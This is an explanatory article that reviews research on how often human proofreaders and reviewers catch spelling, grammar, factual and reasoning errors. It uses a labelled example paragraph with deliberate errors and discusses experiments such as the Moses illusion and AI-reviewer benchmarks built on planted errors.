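# How Often Human Reviewers Catch Conceptual and Surface Errors in Written Work

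## What are surface and conceptual errors, and how is detection measured?

Review means reading written work to find errors before other people rely on it, and it is usually done by someone other than the author. Publishers employ proofreaders, scientific journals send manuscripts to other scientists (peer review), senior accountants read the files of junior ones, and some companies inspect spreadsheets and software code line by line. Since at least the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how well review works, mostly by giving people a text with known errors and counting how many they report. The counts vary widely by type of error.

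A surface error is one that a reader can see from the wording or layout alone, such as a misspelling or a heading at the wrong level. A conceptual error is an error of fact, reasoning, method or framing that a reader can see only with knowledge of the subject, the evidence or the purpose of the text. These are the ends of a scale, and most errors in professional writing fall somewhere along it, depending on what the reader has to compare the text with to see them. The following invented paragraph, from a consultant's report to a company that wants to know whether to close its Leeds depot, contains one error of each kind.

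> Teh (a) Leeds depot handled 12,000 orders last year, down form (b) 15,000 the year before, and its costs has (c) not fallen with them. After this 30% drop (d), the York depot, only ten miles away (e), could take over the work. Orders began to fall in the month after Leeds changed its delivery hours, so the new hours drove customers away (f). Closing Leeds would save £2.1 million a year, the depot's full cost including its share of head-office rent (g). We recommend closure by June. (h)

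| Error | What is wrong | What the reader must compare the text with |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nonword error | "Teh" is not a word | A dictionary |
| (b) Word error | "Form" is a word, but the writer meant "from" | The meaning of the sentence |
| (c) Grammar error | "Costs" needs "have" | The rest of the sentence and the rules of grammar |
| (d) Discrepancy | A fall from 15,000 to 12,000 is 20% | Another figure, in a real report often on another page |
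| (e) False fact | York is about 25 miles from Leeds by road | The world, here a map |
| (f) Unsupported inference | Orders may have fallen for some other reason | The evidence, and other explanations of it |
| (g) Wrong method | The company will go on paying head-office rent after the closure | The decision the client faces, and how such a sum should work |
| (h) Omission | The paragraph contains no cost of closing: no redundancy pay, no penalty on the lease | The purpose of the work |

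The mark (h) comes after the last full stop because there are no words to attach it to. Similarly, Panko (2008) says in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* that when a builder leaves out something the requirements call for, an inspector is unlikely to discover the omission by looking at the spreadsheet.

Psychologists have described in some detail the extra work involved at the bottom of the scale. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, point out that a proofreader can catch "trcak" for "track" just by checking whether the letters form a word. "Trial" for "trail" passes that check, so the proofreader has to know which word it is, what it means, and whether another word would fit the sentence better. For discrepancies and errors higher on the scale, the proofreader has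 to compare the sentence with something outside it.

The order of the upper steps is only rough. A factual error may be much easier to spot, if the reader happens to know the correct fact, than a discrepancy between a figure on page 3 and one on page 40. That kind of discrepancy is on the border between surface and conceptual errors, because both figures are in the text but the reader has to compare them.

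Other fields classify errors differently, by how they arose. Psychologists separate slips, where the person had the right intention but carried it out wrongly, from mistakes, where the plan itself was wrong. One group of spreadsheet researchers separated "device" errors, such as typing the wrong key, from "domain" errors, which involve knowledge of accounting. A reviewer usually cannot tell from the finished page how an error arose. For example, Panko and a colleague independently classified 209 errors in students' spreadsheets and disagreed about only one, which appeared in three spreadsheets where students had added expenses to revenues to get income. One researcher called this an error of logic and the other a mechanical slip. In both cases, a reviewer needs to know that income is revenue minus expenses to catch the error. Still, classifying errors by origin mostly produces the same groups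 as dividing them into surface and conceptual errors. These divisions matter because detection rates vary with the type of error. A table in *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives admittedly rough rates for spreadsheets, from 85% or more for slips to about zero for omissions and other faults in the overall model.

### Severity is a separate matter

The scale does not rank errors by the harm they do. Suppose a column of doses reads 0.5 mg, 0.5 mg, 5.0 mg, 0.5 mg. A reader who knows no pharmacology can see from the layout that a decimal point has probably moved, so this is a surface error, but a nurse who follows the table would give ten times the intended dose. The treatment of head-office rent in the Leeds paragraph is a conceptual error, but it may do no harm, because the client would make the same decision if the true saving still far exceeded the cost of closing.

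Panko and Halverson proposed measuring the magnitude of a spreadsheet error either by its size as a percentage of the correct final figure or by whether somebody would have decided differently without it. Either measure works for any type of error. It is harder to agree on the magnitude of errors in prose. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, thought some of the discrepancies they had found were more serious than others, but could not agree on how to rank them.

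Some studies still grade errors by severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems as reviewers by inserting "subtle", "clear" and "blatant" errors into scientific papers. These labels describe how glaring an error is at least as much as how harmful it is. The authors warn that the labels are comparable only within one type of error, so a subtle citation error and a subtle mathematical error may not be equally hard to find.

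### The detection rate and its denominator

The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the known errors in a text that a reviewer reports. Measuring it requires knowing which errors the text contains. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with errors in data that researchers collect from published papers, points out that real data carry no labels marking the wrong values, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a checker finds.

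Researchers can determine how many errors a text contains in two ways. They can insert the errors themselves, so that the total is certain. These are called planted errors (also "seeded" or "injected"). Or they can search a text with natural errors for so long that their list is probably close to complete.

Cole and colleagues looked for discrepancies in a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. They defined a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true. For example, the report gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, but each patient makes up 0.5%, so no whole number of patients comes to 18.1%. The researchers found 37 discrepancies through prolonged analysis. They then asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures, and these readers found two more. If every reader had found all 39 discrepancies, there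 would have been 10,140 detections. There were 474, or 4.7%.

The researchers also reduced the denominator. They had first counted cases where the report failed to mark a statistically significant change with an asterisk. During peer review of their study, they removed most of these because a reader might have noticed the missing asterisk and reasonably decided that it fell outside the definition. The scoring was also somewhat generous, since a reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for all discrepancies of that type in the table.

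A list of errors that grows during a study is probably still incomplete. If everyone involved had overlooked another 39 discrepancies, the true detection rate would have been about 2.3%. Measured detection rates for natural errors therefore tend to be too high, by an unknown amount.

The detection rate also depends on what it averages over. In the same study, the overall rate was 4.7%, but 38% of readers found at least one discrepancy. Eighteen percent of readers noticed the easiest discrepancy, and none noticed that the figures implied a patient with an impossible negative score on a heart function scale. Pooling reviewers also changes the rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93.

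The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of errors in the text. A reviewer who catches 90% of misspellings and 20% of bad inferences would catch 55% of all errors in a text with equal numbers of each, but 83% in a text with nine misspellings for every bad inference. Litvak spread his errors evenly over categories, and says that the distribution of errors in real papers is unknown. In any study that plants errors, the designer chooses the mix, which is a good reason to look at detection rates by type.

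### Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones?

Software testers have long planted faults in programs, partly to estimate how many other faults remain. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that this method assumes the planted faults are as difficult to detect as the ones already there. There is some evidence that planted faults are easier to detect and some that they are harder.

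*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that planted errors were easier to catch than real ones. It tested twelve language models as reviewers on real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The real bugs were mistakes language models had made when writing the code. Across all twelve reviewers, 28 of 504 real bugs were missed, compared with 9 of 504 planted ones. A plausible explanation is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, such as a "greater than" to a "less than", in code that is otherwise sound, whereas a real bug sits inside code that a model generated to look right throughout.

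Older work on software suggests the opposite. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises experiments in which hand-planted faults could lead researchers to underestimate how well a set of tests detects faults. Those experiments used automatic tests, not readers, so they show only that planted faults can be harder to detect than real ones.

Detection rates depend heavily on the researcher's aim in planting the errors. Litvak discarded his first set because the AI systems found the errors too easily. He then made harder ones, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how its main measure was calculated. *FLAWS* (2025), another test set of scientific papers with planted errors, used automatic filters to remove invalid and easy errors. The filters kept 1,560 of the 4,025 errors proposed by one language model and 632 of the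 9,154 proposed by another. A low detection rate on such a set is partly a result of the filtering. The number of errors per paper may also matter. Zubeldia and colleagues put no more than four errors into each copy of a paper because they judged this closer to what a reviewer meets in practice.

### False alarms and precision

A reviewer who flags every sentence as wrong has a detection rate of 100%, so a study must also count false alarms, which are correct passages flagged as wrong. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct. If a text contains exactly 10 errors, all planted, and a reviewer raises 20 flags, 6 of which are correct, the detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the precision is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The other 14 flags are false alarms, which somebody has to spend time on.

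Where readers judge one sentence at a time, psychologists often combine the two sides in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, no matter how often they report an error. In the nonword experiment by Schotter and colleagues, readers caught 89% of the sentences with errors and wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct ones, for an average d′ of 3.05.

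Precision is much harder to establish on whole documents, because a real paper contains natural errors besides the planted ones. A flag that matches nothing on the researcher's list may still be correct. One system that Litvak tested made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, while another made 125 and caught 30. He did not check the remaining comments, so the precision of both is unknown. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured precision by checking 316 flags by hand in 60 published papers. It measured recall by planting errors in five of its authors' own papers, without counting any errors those five already had. Zubeldia and colleagues had each system review a copy with no planted errors, then used other AI models and mechanical checks to judge whether each clear objection was a real fault, a false alarm or ambiguous. That seems the soundest of the three methods, though it depends on the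 quality of the judges.

Human readers raise false alarms too, especially when they have been told to look for errors. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, gave 36 students short history paragraphs and told them that some contained a contradiction. When a paragraph had none, students said so in only 29% of their answers. Many objected to a statement that clashed with what they believed about the period. The researchers were counting only contradictions, so they scored these objections as false alarms, although the students were reporting suspected factual errors.

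### Noticing, reporting and correcting

Nearly all the figures in this literature are based on the errors readers reported, so they can leave out problems that readers noticed but didn't mention, and include problems that readers couldn't correct.

In their main experiment, Baker and Anderson had 90 students read passages on a computer that recorded the time they spent on each sentence. Students spent longer on sentences that contradicted something else in the passage. When the researchers later asked which sentence was inconsistent, about a third of the answers were wrong, and students who had slowed down were no more likely to answer correctly than those who had not. An earlier study by Baker suggests why some problems that readers notice go unreported. Students identified only 38% of the confusing passages, but their accounts afterwards showed that many had made an inference that resolved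 the problem or had dismissed it as trivial. The 38% detection rate therefore understates how often students noticed something, though it is still the relevant figure for a client who needs to be told about the error.

Correction has to be tested separately from detection. Hacker (1994), in *Text Revision*, asked people to find spelling, grammar and meaning errors in a text, and in a separate session to correct the same errors in exercises. For grammar and meaning, people who could not correct an error did not detect it, but many who could correct it had still missed it. Plumb (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, similarly found that high-school and college students failed to correct planted errors mainly because they did not find them, and that they already had most of the knowledge needed to correct them.

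Reporting can also fail when nobody accepts the report. Panko describes errors that one team member pointed out and the others ignored. He and Halverson named them Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom no one believed. These errors are hard to prove even after someone has noticed them, which is common for errors of method or framing but rare for misspellings.

### Instructions and time

The same readers can produce different detection rates depending on their instructions. Schotter and colleagues note that earlier proofreading studies generally told people to emphasise speed, because otherwise they would have caught nearly every error, leaving no differences to study. Rates from those experiments are presumably lower than a careful proofreader would achieve. Rates from Cole and colleagues may instead be higher than an ordinary journal reader would achieve, because the study set no time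 limit and told readers exactly what to look for. Readers who spent longer found more errors, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

Reviewers may also miss errors that their instructions don't mention. Panko compares two experiments on spreadsheet inspection. Inspectors in one found far fewer clerical errors, such as misspelled labels, than inspectors in the other, perhaps because no one had told them to look for any. A task can also shift attention towards meaning without mentioning errors. In a second experiment by Hacker, people who answered questions about the text detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as people who did not, but detection of spelling and grammar errors did not change.

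Instructions do not always change how people read, however. Baker and Anderson warned half of their 90 students about contradictions beforehand, but those students did no better than the rest, possibly because the prospect of a test had made everyone read carefully. In the study by Cole and colleagues, only 30% of the readers said afterwards that they had searched both of the report's main tables for discrepancies. Many of the others had been reading for the conclusions.

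## How many spelling, word and grammar errors do proofreaders catch?

The first three errors in the Leeds paragraph, "teh", "form" for "from" and "its costs has", are of the kinds proofreaders traditionally look for. In three experiments in English, readers who were looking for errors caught most misspellings that were not words, such as "teh". Schotter and colleagues' readers caught 89% of them in single sentences, and readers of longer texts in the other two experiments caught 83% and 76%. The rates for most other errors are lower, though they don't always rank in the order one would expect.

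### Misspellings, repeated words and missing words

The 83% comes from Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*. They gave psychology students at the University of Pittsburgh a 14-page text adapted from the Wikipedia article on Al Gore. It had 40 misspellings, 10 words typed twice in a row and 10 missing words. Each misspelling swapped one vowel for another, as in "systim", so it still sounded like the intended word. The first group had to mark all three types of error while reading at a natural pace, because questions about the content would follow. Two more groups read the same text with different instructions.

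| Instructions | Students | Misspellings caught | Repeated words caught | Missing words caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 71 | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find errors | 52 | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text, and please circle any errors you notice | 49 | 71% | 31% | 34% |

The low catch rate for repeated words is surprising, because seeing that "but but" is wrong takes no knowledge of the subject and little knowledge of English. Students missed about half of these surface errors even though they had just read a definition of them. One possible reason is that readers' eyes skip many short words.

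The rates for misspellings are somewhat inflated. In the first group, the researchers left out two students who had marked no misspellings, and six of the 80 misspellings because too few students noticed them. In the third group, they left out 14 of the 63 students because they had circled nothing. If those 14 counted as having found no misspellings, the rate would fall from 71% to about 55%. The lower rate is probably a better estimate for a colleague who reads a report for its content and has only a vague idea that pointing out typos would help.

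All these misspellings were nonwords. Word errors, such as "form" for "from", are harder to catch. In the two eye-tracking experiments in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, people detected them less often than nonword errors. They also detected errors in function words (small grammatical words such as "of", "to" and "the") less often than errors in content words. Readers pay function words little attention even in text without errors. The psychologist Alice Healy found that people who have to mark every "t" in a passage are especially likely to overlook the one in "the".

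### Spelling, grammar and meaning errors in the same text

To compare types of error fairly, an experiment should put them all in the same text and give it to the same readers. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, did this with 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79. Each passage had about 350 words and contained eight spelling, eight grammar and eight meaning errors. The spelling errors were nonwords such as "graeter". The grammar errors were mostly small mistakes in agreement, punctuation or capitalisation. The meaning errors were wrong words, such as "moon" for "sun", or swapped words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". Participants had seven minutes per passage to mark and correct the errors.

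The proofreaders found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. The rate for meaning errors, which require following what the sentence says, was roughly half the rate for spelling errors, which can be seen within one word. Some of the meaning errors were close to conceptual errors. A sentence that swaps smokers and nonsmokers may be correct English, and only a reader who is thinking about smoking will notice the error.

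Shafto also had people correct passages in which bold italics marked each error. They corrected 83% of all errors in these passages, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. If the two sets of passages were equally hard, more than half of the failures in ordinary proofreading came from not noticing the error. Hacker and Plumb likewise found that people overlook many errors they know how to correct.

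Noticing a misspelling seems largely automatic, whereas noticing that a sentence has the wrong meaning takes attention. In Shafto's experiment, older adults were about as good as young ones at catching spelling errors but worse at catching grammar and meaning errors. Shafto also cites earlier experiments in which noise did not affect how well people caught errors within a single word but made them miss more of the errors that depend on context. Proofreaders in an open-plan office may therefore catch typos about as well as they would in a quiet room but miss more errors in the content.

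The experiment was small, and its texts had about one error every 15 words, far more than any document a professional reviewer would see. There appears to be no large study that compares spelling, grammar and meaning errors in the same text. Hacker used the same three categories and also found that people detected spelling errors more often than meaning errors, so the order of those two is reasonably secure, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch formatting errors, such as a heading at the wrong level or an inconsistent table layout, so the common belief that reviewers are very good at catching them is plausible but untested.

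### The Danish study of natural errors

The largest of these experiments is Danish and produced a different order. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, recruited 240 high-school students from ten classes. They excluded those who had dyslexia, had learned Danish late, or had misunderstood or not finished the task, which left 211 students aged 17 to 20. The students read two texts, of about 690 and 830 words, containing 100 errors of kinds people make when writing Danish. They had to skim as fast as possible, underline every error they noticed without going back, and then answer questions about the content.

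The students caught 54% of the errors. They did best on word order (71%), followed by verb endings (59%), the gender of articles and adjectives (55%) and misspellings (33%). The rates also varied within each type of error.

| Type of error | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verb in the wrong place | "and at 2 o'clock he arrives", where Danish needs "arrives he" | 71% |
| Wrong verb ending that changes the sound | *han rejse* for *han rejser* ("he travels") | 68% |
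| Wrong verb ending that leaves the sound the same | *han køre* for *han kører* ("he drives") | 50% |
| Article of the wrong gender | *et* for *en* in "a lovely budgie" | 60% |
| Adjective with the wrong gender ending | *dejlig* for *dejligt* in "a lovely pet" | 50% |
| Dropped syllable | *virklig* for *virkelig* ("really") | 43% |
| Missing silent letter | *siste* for *sidste* ("last") | 34% |
| Compound split in two | *by vandring* for *byvandring* ("city walk") | 32% |
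| Single consonant for a double one | *startskudet* for *startskuddet* ("starting signal") | 21% |

Each student caught between 1 and 92 of the 100 errors. Students also underlined an average of about 12 correct words each, and ten underlined more correct words than errors.

Søby and colleagues warn against comparing the four main groups directly, because the errors also differed in other ways, such as their position in the sentence and in the text. They did not run statistical tests between the groups. Still, the 33% rate for misspellings is far enough below the 76% and 83% in the English experiments to need an explanation.

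They attribute this to a difference in the kind of misspelling. Shafto's included switched letters, which make a word sound wrong, whereas most of the Danish ones sounded like the correct word or close to it. They cite a French study by Larigauderie and colleagues (2020) in which typos such as *toujousr* for *toujours* attracted the most attention, followed by grammar errors and then misspellings that sound right.

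Sound cannot be the whole explanation, because "systim" sounds right too and the Pittsburgh students caught most errors of that kind. The Danish students were skimming, which presumably lowered all their rates, but their texts also contained misspellings common among native speakers, which probably matters more. In a spelling quiz afterwards, 115 of the 211 students got at least one of eight words wrong, and students with better scores caught more misspellings in the texts. Some students must have read *virklig* and thought it was correct. According to Hacker, knowing the right spelling may be both necessary and sufficient for detecting a misspelling.

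In grammar, by contrast, the students averaged 16.8 out of 17 on the quiz, so nearly all of them knew the rules, but every student still overlooked errors in the texts. The few who scored lower on the quiz caught fewer grammar errors. Students who said that language errors annoyed them caught slightly more errors of all kinds.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether readers overlook the errors that people like them often make. They counted errors in 71 high-school exam essays and found 10 cases of the word-order error, 67 of wrong gender, 178 confusions of the two verb forms and 1,099 misspellings. Students noticed word-order errors, the rarest type, most often and misspellings, the most common type, least often. The pattern mostly held within each type of error too. Students write *køre* for *kører* far more often than *rejse* for *rejser*, for example, and they also overlook it more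 often. The researchers suggest that familiar mistakes no longer look odd to readers.

This is difficult to prove with natural errors, because people confuse *køre* and *kører* when writing because they sound the same, and the identical sound may also hide the error from readers. One result went against the prediction. Writers leave out the final "-r" of a verb about as often as they add one by mistake, relative to the number of chances to do each, but students caught the missing "-r" slightly more often (61% against 58%). Danes often complain about the missing "-r", which may have made the students watch for it.

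### Why do readers miss errors they could correct?

The usual explanation for missed errors is that skilled readers use the rest of the sentence to predict the next word and need little evidence from the page to confirm it, so they do not read every letter. They can therefore miss an error that roughly matches what they expect.

E-Z Reader, an influential model of eye movements during reading, describes the process in more detail. The reader first checks whether a string of letters looks familiar, which takes less time if the word is common or easy to predict. Once it looks familiar enough, the brain starts planning the eyes' jump to the next word. The reader then identifies the word fully and fits it into the sentence. If it does not fit, the eyes stop or go back, but readers often do this last step only roughly. On this account, a nonword should cause trouble at the first check and a word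 error only at the last step. Søby and colleagues point out, however, that the model does not cover what happens with most kinds of error or explain why the same error stops one reader and not another.

Harris and Perfetti directly tested how predicting a word affects whether readers notice an error in it. Some students read "systim" after "solar", where almost any reader expects "system", and others read it in a version of the sentence where the word was hard to guess. Students caught 86% of misspellings in hard-to-guess words. In easy-to-guess words, they caught 84% of misspellings in stressed syllables and 77% in unstressed ones. Apparently readers hear the rhythm of a word in their heads, and the stress draws some attention to the letters in that syllable. The effect of stress on predictable words is less certain than the effect of prediction, because it held when the researchers averaged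 over students but not when they averaged over words.

Prediction therefore made a difference of about six percentage points, compared with a 37-point gap between spelling and meaning errors in Shafto's experiment. Prediction does cause some missed typos, but these figures give little reason to think it is the main cause. It may matter more for word errors, but the Pittsburgh misspellings were all nonwords, so they don't show whether it does.

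How proofreaders read also depends on which errors they are looking for. Schotter and colleagues recorded eye movements while people read for understanding and while they proofread. When the errors were nonwords, proofreaders spent extra time on uncommon words, but a word's predictability affected them no more than it did in ordinary reading. When the errors were real words in the wrong place, predictability also affected them more than in ordinary reading. Proofreaders seem to check more closely how a word fits the sentence only when the task requires it, so someone looking for misspellings may not check the sense of the text any more closely than an ordinary reader does.

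Proofreaders may even pay less attention to meaning than ordinary readers do. In *One page of text*, another eye-tracking study, people checking spelling took longer over a page than people reading it normally, moved their eyes in shorter jumps and understood less of the content. The study describes them as inspecting words rather than reading them. In Harris and Perfetti's study, however, students told only to find errors answered 88% of the questions about the content correctly, the same as students told to read for understanding, but there were only four questions, all of them simple. A reviewer who spends an hour on typos may well understand the argument less than one who spends the hour reading, and a proper test of this with difficult material would be useful.

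### Is it harder to proofread your own writing?

Most writers think errors are harder to find in their own writing, and prediction would explain this, because nobody can predict a text better than its author. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students write an essay about student life for 30 minutes and proofread an essay 20 minutes later. A typical error was "The best part of student like is socializing." Students found fewer errors in their own essay than in an unfamiliar one by somebody else. But they were better at finding errors in somebody else's essay if they had first read a corrected version. Some familiarity with a text apparently helps, perhaps because it leaves more attention free for the wording. The researchers repeated the experiment with two weeks between writing and proofreading, and concluded that people probably miss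 errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, rather than because they wrote it.

Later evidence that people are worse at proofreading their own writing is weaker. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* found no disadvantage in its first experiment. In the second, people studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and the disadvantage was still small and not statistically significant. Research on familiarity is also contradictory. Harris and Perfetti list experiments in which reading a passage beforehand made people better at proofreading it, and another in which detection got worse as familiarity increased. So for typos, a second reader probably has only a modest advantage over an author who has put the text aside for a while.

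The choice of second reader may matter more, since proofreaders differ so much. Among the Pittsburgh students, those with larger vocabularies caught more misspellings (a correlation of 0.42), and vocabulary predicted this better than spelling skill did. In the *Revisiting* experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) proofread better, but reading comprehension, working memory and processing speed made no clear difference.

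Authors proofreading their own work could try reading it aloud. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment with grammar and word-choice errors that a standard checker is unlikely to find. People caught far more of these errors when they read aloud than when they read silently or in a font that was hard to read, probably because reading aloud made them say every word, including short ones they would otherwise skip. Each text had only one to five errors, which made it more like a finished document than the texts in most of these experiments.

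### Spell-checkers

Spell-checkers flag nearly all nonwords and many repeated words, so the mistakes left in a modern draft are mostly word errors, missing words and errors of grammar and sense. Proofreaders' high detection rates for nonwords are therefore a poor predictor of how clean a document will be after proofreading.

Spelling and grammar checkers can also affect how people read. In an American experiment, 65 university students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong.

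The checker helped all students correct more of the errors it flagged in the letter, and those with low scores on a standardised verbal test did as well as those with high scores. When it flagged correct text, both groups did worse than without the software because they followed its advice and introduced errors. The checker also missed some errors. With it off, students with high verbal scores found many more of these than the others did. With it on, they left about twice as many uncorrected and lost their advantage completely, presumably because they assumed that a sentence without a coloured line was fine. Checkers have improved a great deal since 2003 and miss fewer errors, but that gives people even more reason to trust an unmarked sentence.

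## Why do readers miss contradictions and false statements?

The Leeds paragraph's false claim that York is ten miles away has no spelling or grammar errors, and readers who do not know the area will probably miss it. But people also miss false statements about things they know well. Psychologists have studied this for decades with a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who took the animals.

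Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on this in 1981, and the effect is now known as the Moses illusion. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the ordinary answer to such questions 52% of the time, even though they knew the facts. When participants judged statements as true or false instead, they missed about 27% of the errors. Almost nobody missed the error when Nixon replaced Moses.

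Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people. In one, 200 Americans answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false word. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form", but people missed about half of the errors. The researchers then asked for the facts directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Excluding questions about facts people did not know lowered the share of missed errors by only two percentage points.

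Their article contains several errors of the same kind. The introduction has Noah taking "two kinds of each animal" onto the Ark. A later passage reverses the names, suggesting that participants might have known Noah didn't take the animals but been unable to recall the name Moses. Another sentence swaps two averages, so people appear to have rejected the correct questions far more often than the false ones. Two experts on the Moses illusion missed these errors, which then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

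### What does it take to notice the error?

To catch the false distance in the Leeds paragraph, a reader has to remember roughly how far York is from Leeds, compare that with ten miles, decide that the report is wrong, and think the error worth mentioning. For the 30% drop, the reader needs no outside knowledge but has to keep both order figures in mind. Experiments have found that readers fail at all of these steps, though more at some than others.

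The first step is difficult even when both claims are in the text. Markman (1979) had children aged about 8 to 12 listen to short essays. One essay said that the bottom of the ocean is too dark for fish to see colours, and then that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Many children, including some of the oldest, found nothing wrong with essays like this. Epstein, Glenberg and Bradley (1984) studied the "illusion of knowing" in adult readers, who may miss a contradiction in a text and still believe they have understood it well. The researchers proposed that readers notice a contradiction only if both claims are active in their memory at the same time.

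Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave secondary-school students short passages with contradictions. One passage said that scientists produce superconductivity by cooling certain materials, then said a few sentences later that they produce it by heating them. Students who missed a contradiction often left out one of the two claims when they recalled the passage. They apparently missed it because they gave the first claim so much weight that the second never became part of their understanding of the text.

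With the Moses question, only one of the two claims is on the page, and the reader has to supply the other from memory. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe how Reder and Kusbit tried to find out which step fails:

- **Reading the word.** If people skipped over "Moses", they should have spent less time on it when they missed the error. In fact, they spent at least as long on it as when they caught the error.
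- **Remembering the fact.** Some people studied the correct facts just before the test. They answered questions faster and knew more of the answers, but they caught no more errors.
- **Reporting the error.** People might notice the error and politely answer the question they think was meant. Catching errors should then be easier than ignoring them. But people told to ignore errors answered faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to catch them.

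Reder and Kusbit concluded that people miss the error because they compare a sentence with their memory only roughly and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded men from the Bible with a story about water, so Moses fits well enough in a question about the ark, but Nixon does not. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way, because people rarely meet a fact again in exactly the form they learned it.

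Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, think instead that people often judge whether a statement is true without retrieving the relevant fact at all. Studying the fact beforehand would not prevent this, so Reder and Kusbit's second test does not quite rule out this explanation. Cantor and Marsh asked biology and history graduate students questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some, even when the false words were bold and underlined. Under either explanation, a reviewer can know a fact well and still accept a sentence that contradicts it.

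### Errors that fit the story

If readers compare only roughly, they should miss errors more often when they fit the rest of the text, and experiments find that they do. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) compiles the results of two decades of research on such illusions. In a Dutch experiment, people missed 29% of false words that were closely related to the correct one and 16% of those less closely related.

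Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% did. Both versions used the word "survivors", but people expect burials after a plane crash, so that version sounded reasonable. Similar names may also be enough to make people miss an error. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes how people accept a question about what Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, said when he first set foot on the moon. Two subsidiaries with similar names could presumably cause the same confusion in a business report.

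People also miss more false statements in subordinate clauses than in main clauses. In an experiment by Baker and Wagner (1987), people who listened to sentences caught 89% of false statements in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses. When they read short paragraphs and underlined false information, the rates were 80% and 69%. Writers tend to put what they take for granted into subordinate clauses and asides, and readers check these less carefully. The distance to York in the Leeds paragraph is such an aside, although the recommendation partly depends on it.

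### Doubts that readers do not act on

Readers sometimes sense that something is wrong without identifying it. Baker and Anderson's students slowed down at contradictions they could not point out afterwards. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people are less confident when they miss a false word in a question than when they answer a normal question. Participants first had to answer quickly while doing a second task, then could reconsider for as long as they wanted, and their confidence was already lower in the first answer.

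Some people also caught the error in their first answer, so catching it does not always take slow, careful thought. Beucler and colleagues argue that the false word triggers both a wrong intuition and a correct one, and that whether a person catches the error depends on which is stronger. This differs from the earlier common view that everyone's first impression is wrong and careful people then correct it.

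When readers have a doubt, they may resolve it in the text's favour, as many of Baker's students did. This is usually sensible, because most apparent contradictions in published texts come from the reader's misunderstanding or from loose wording. But a reviewer should write the doubt down. These experiments did not test whether that would catch many of the missed errors, but readers' lower confidence suggests it might catch some.

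Experiments on trick questions provide the least evidence about the last step, deciding to report an error. A junior employee who suspects an error in a senior colleague's report may well have a reason to keep quiet, which laboratory participants do not have when they notice the error in a question about Moses.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study accidents have another explanation for why conceptual errors are hard to find. They distinguish slips (a right intention badly carried out) from mistakes (a wrong plan). *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) sets out this account, which draws on work by Norman and Reason. People detect an error by comparing what happened with what they intended. Someone who types "teh" sees a word they did not intend, but the consultant who included head-office rent in the savings meant to include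 it and so sees nothing wrong on the page.

Reason also divides mistakes into two kinds. In a rule-based mistake, someone applies a familiar solution to the wrong situation or misremembers it. In a knowledge-based mistake, someone lacks the knowledge or mental capacity to solve a new problem. He predicts that both are harder to detect than slips and that often only someone else notices them.

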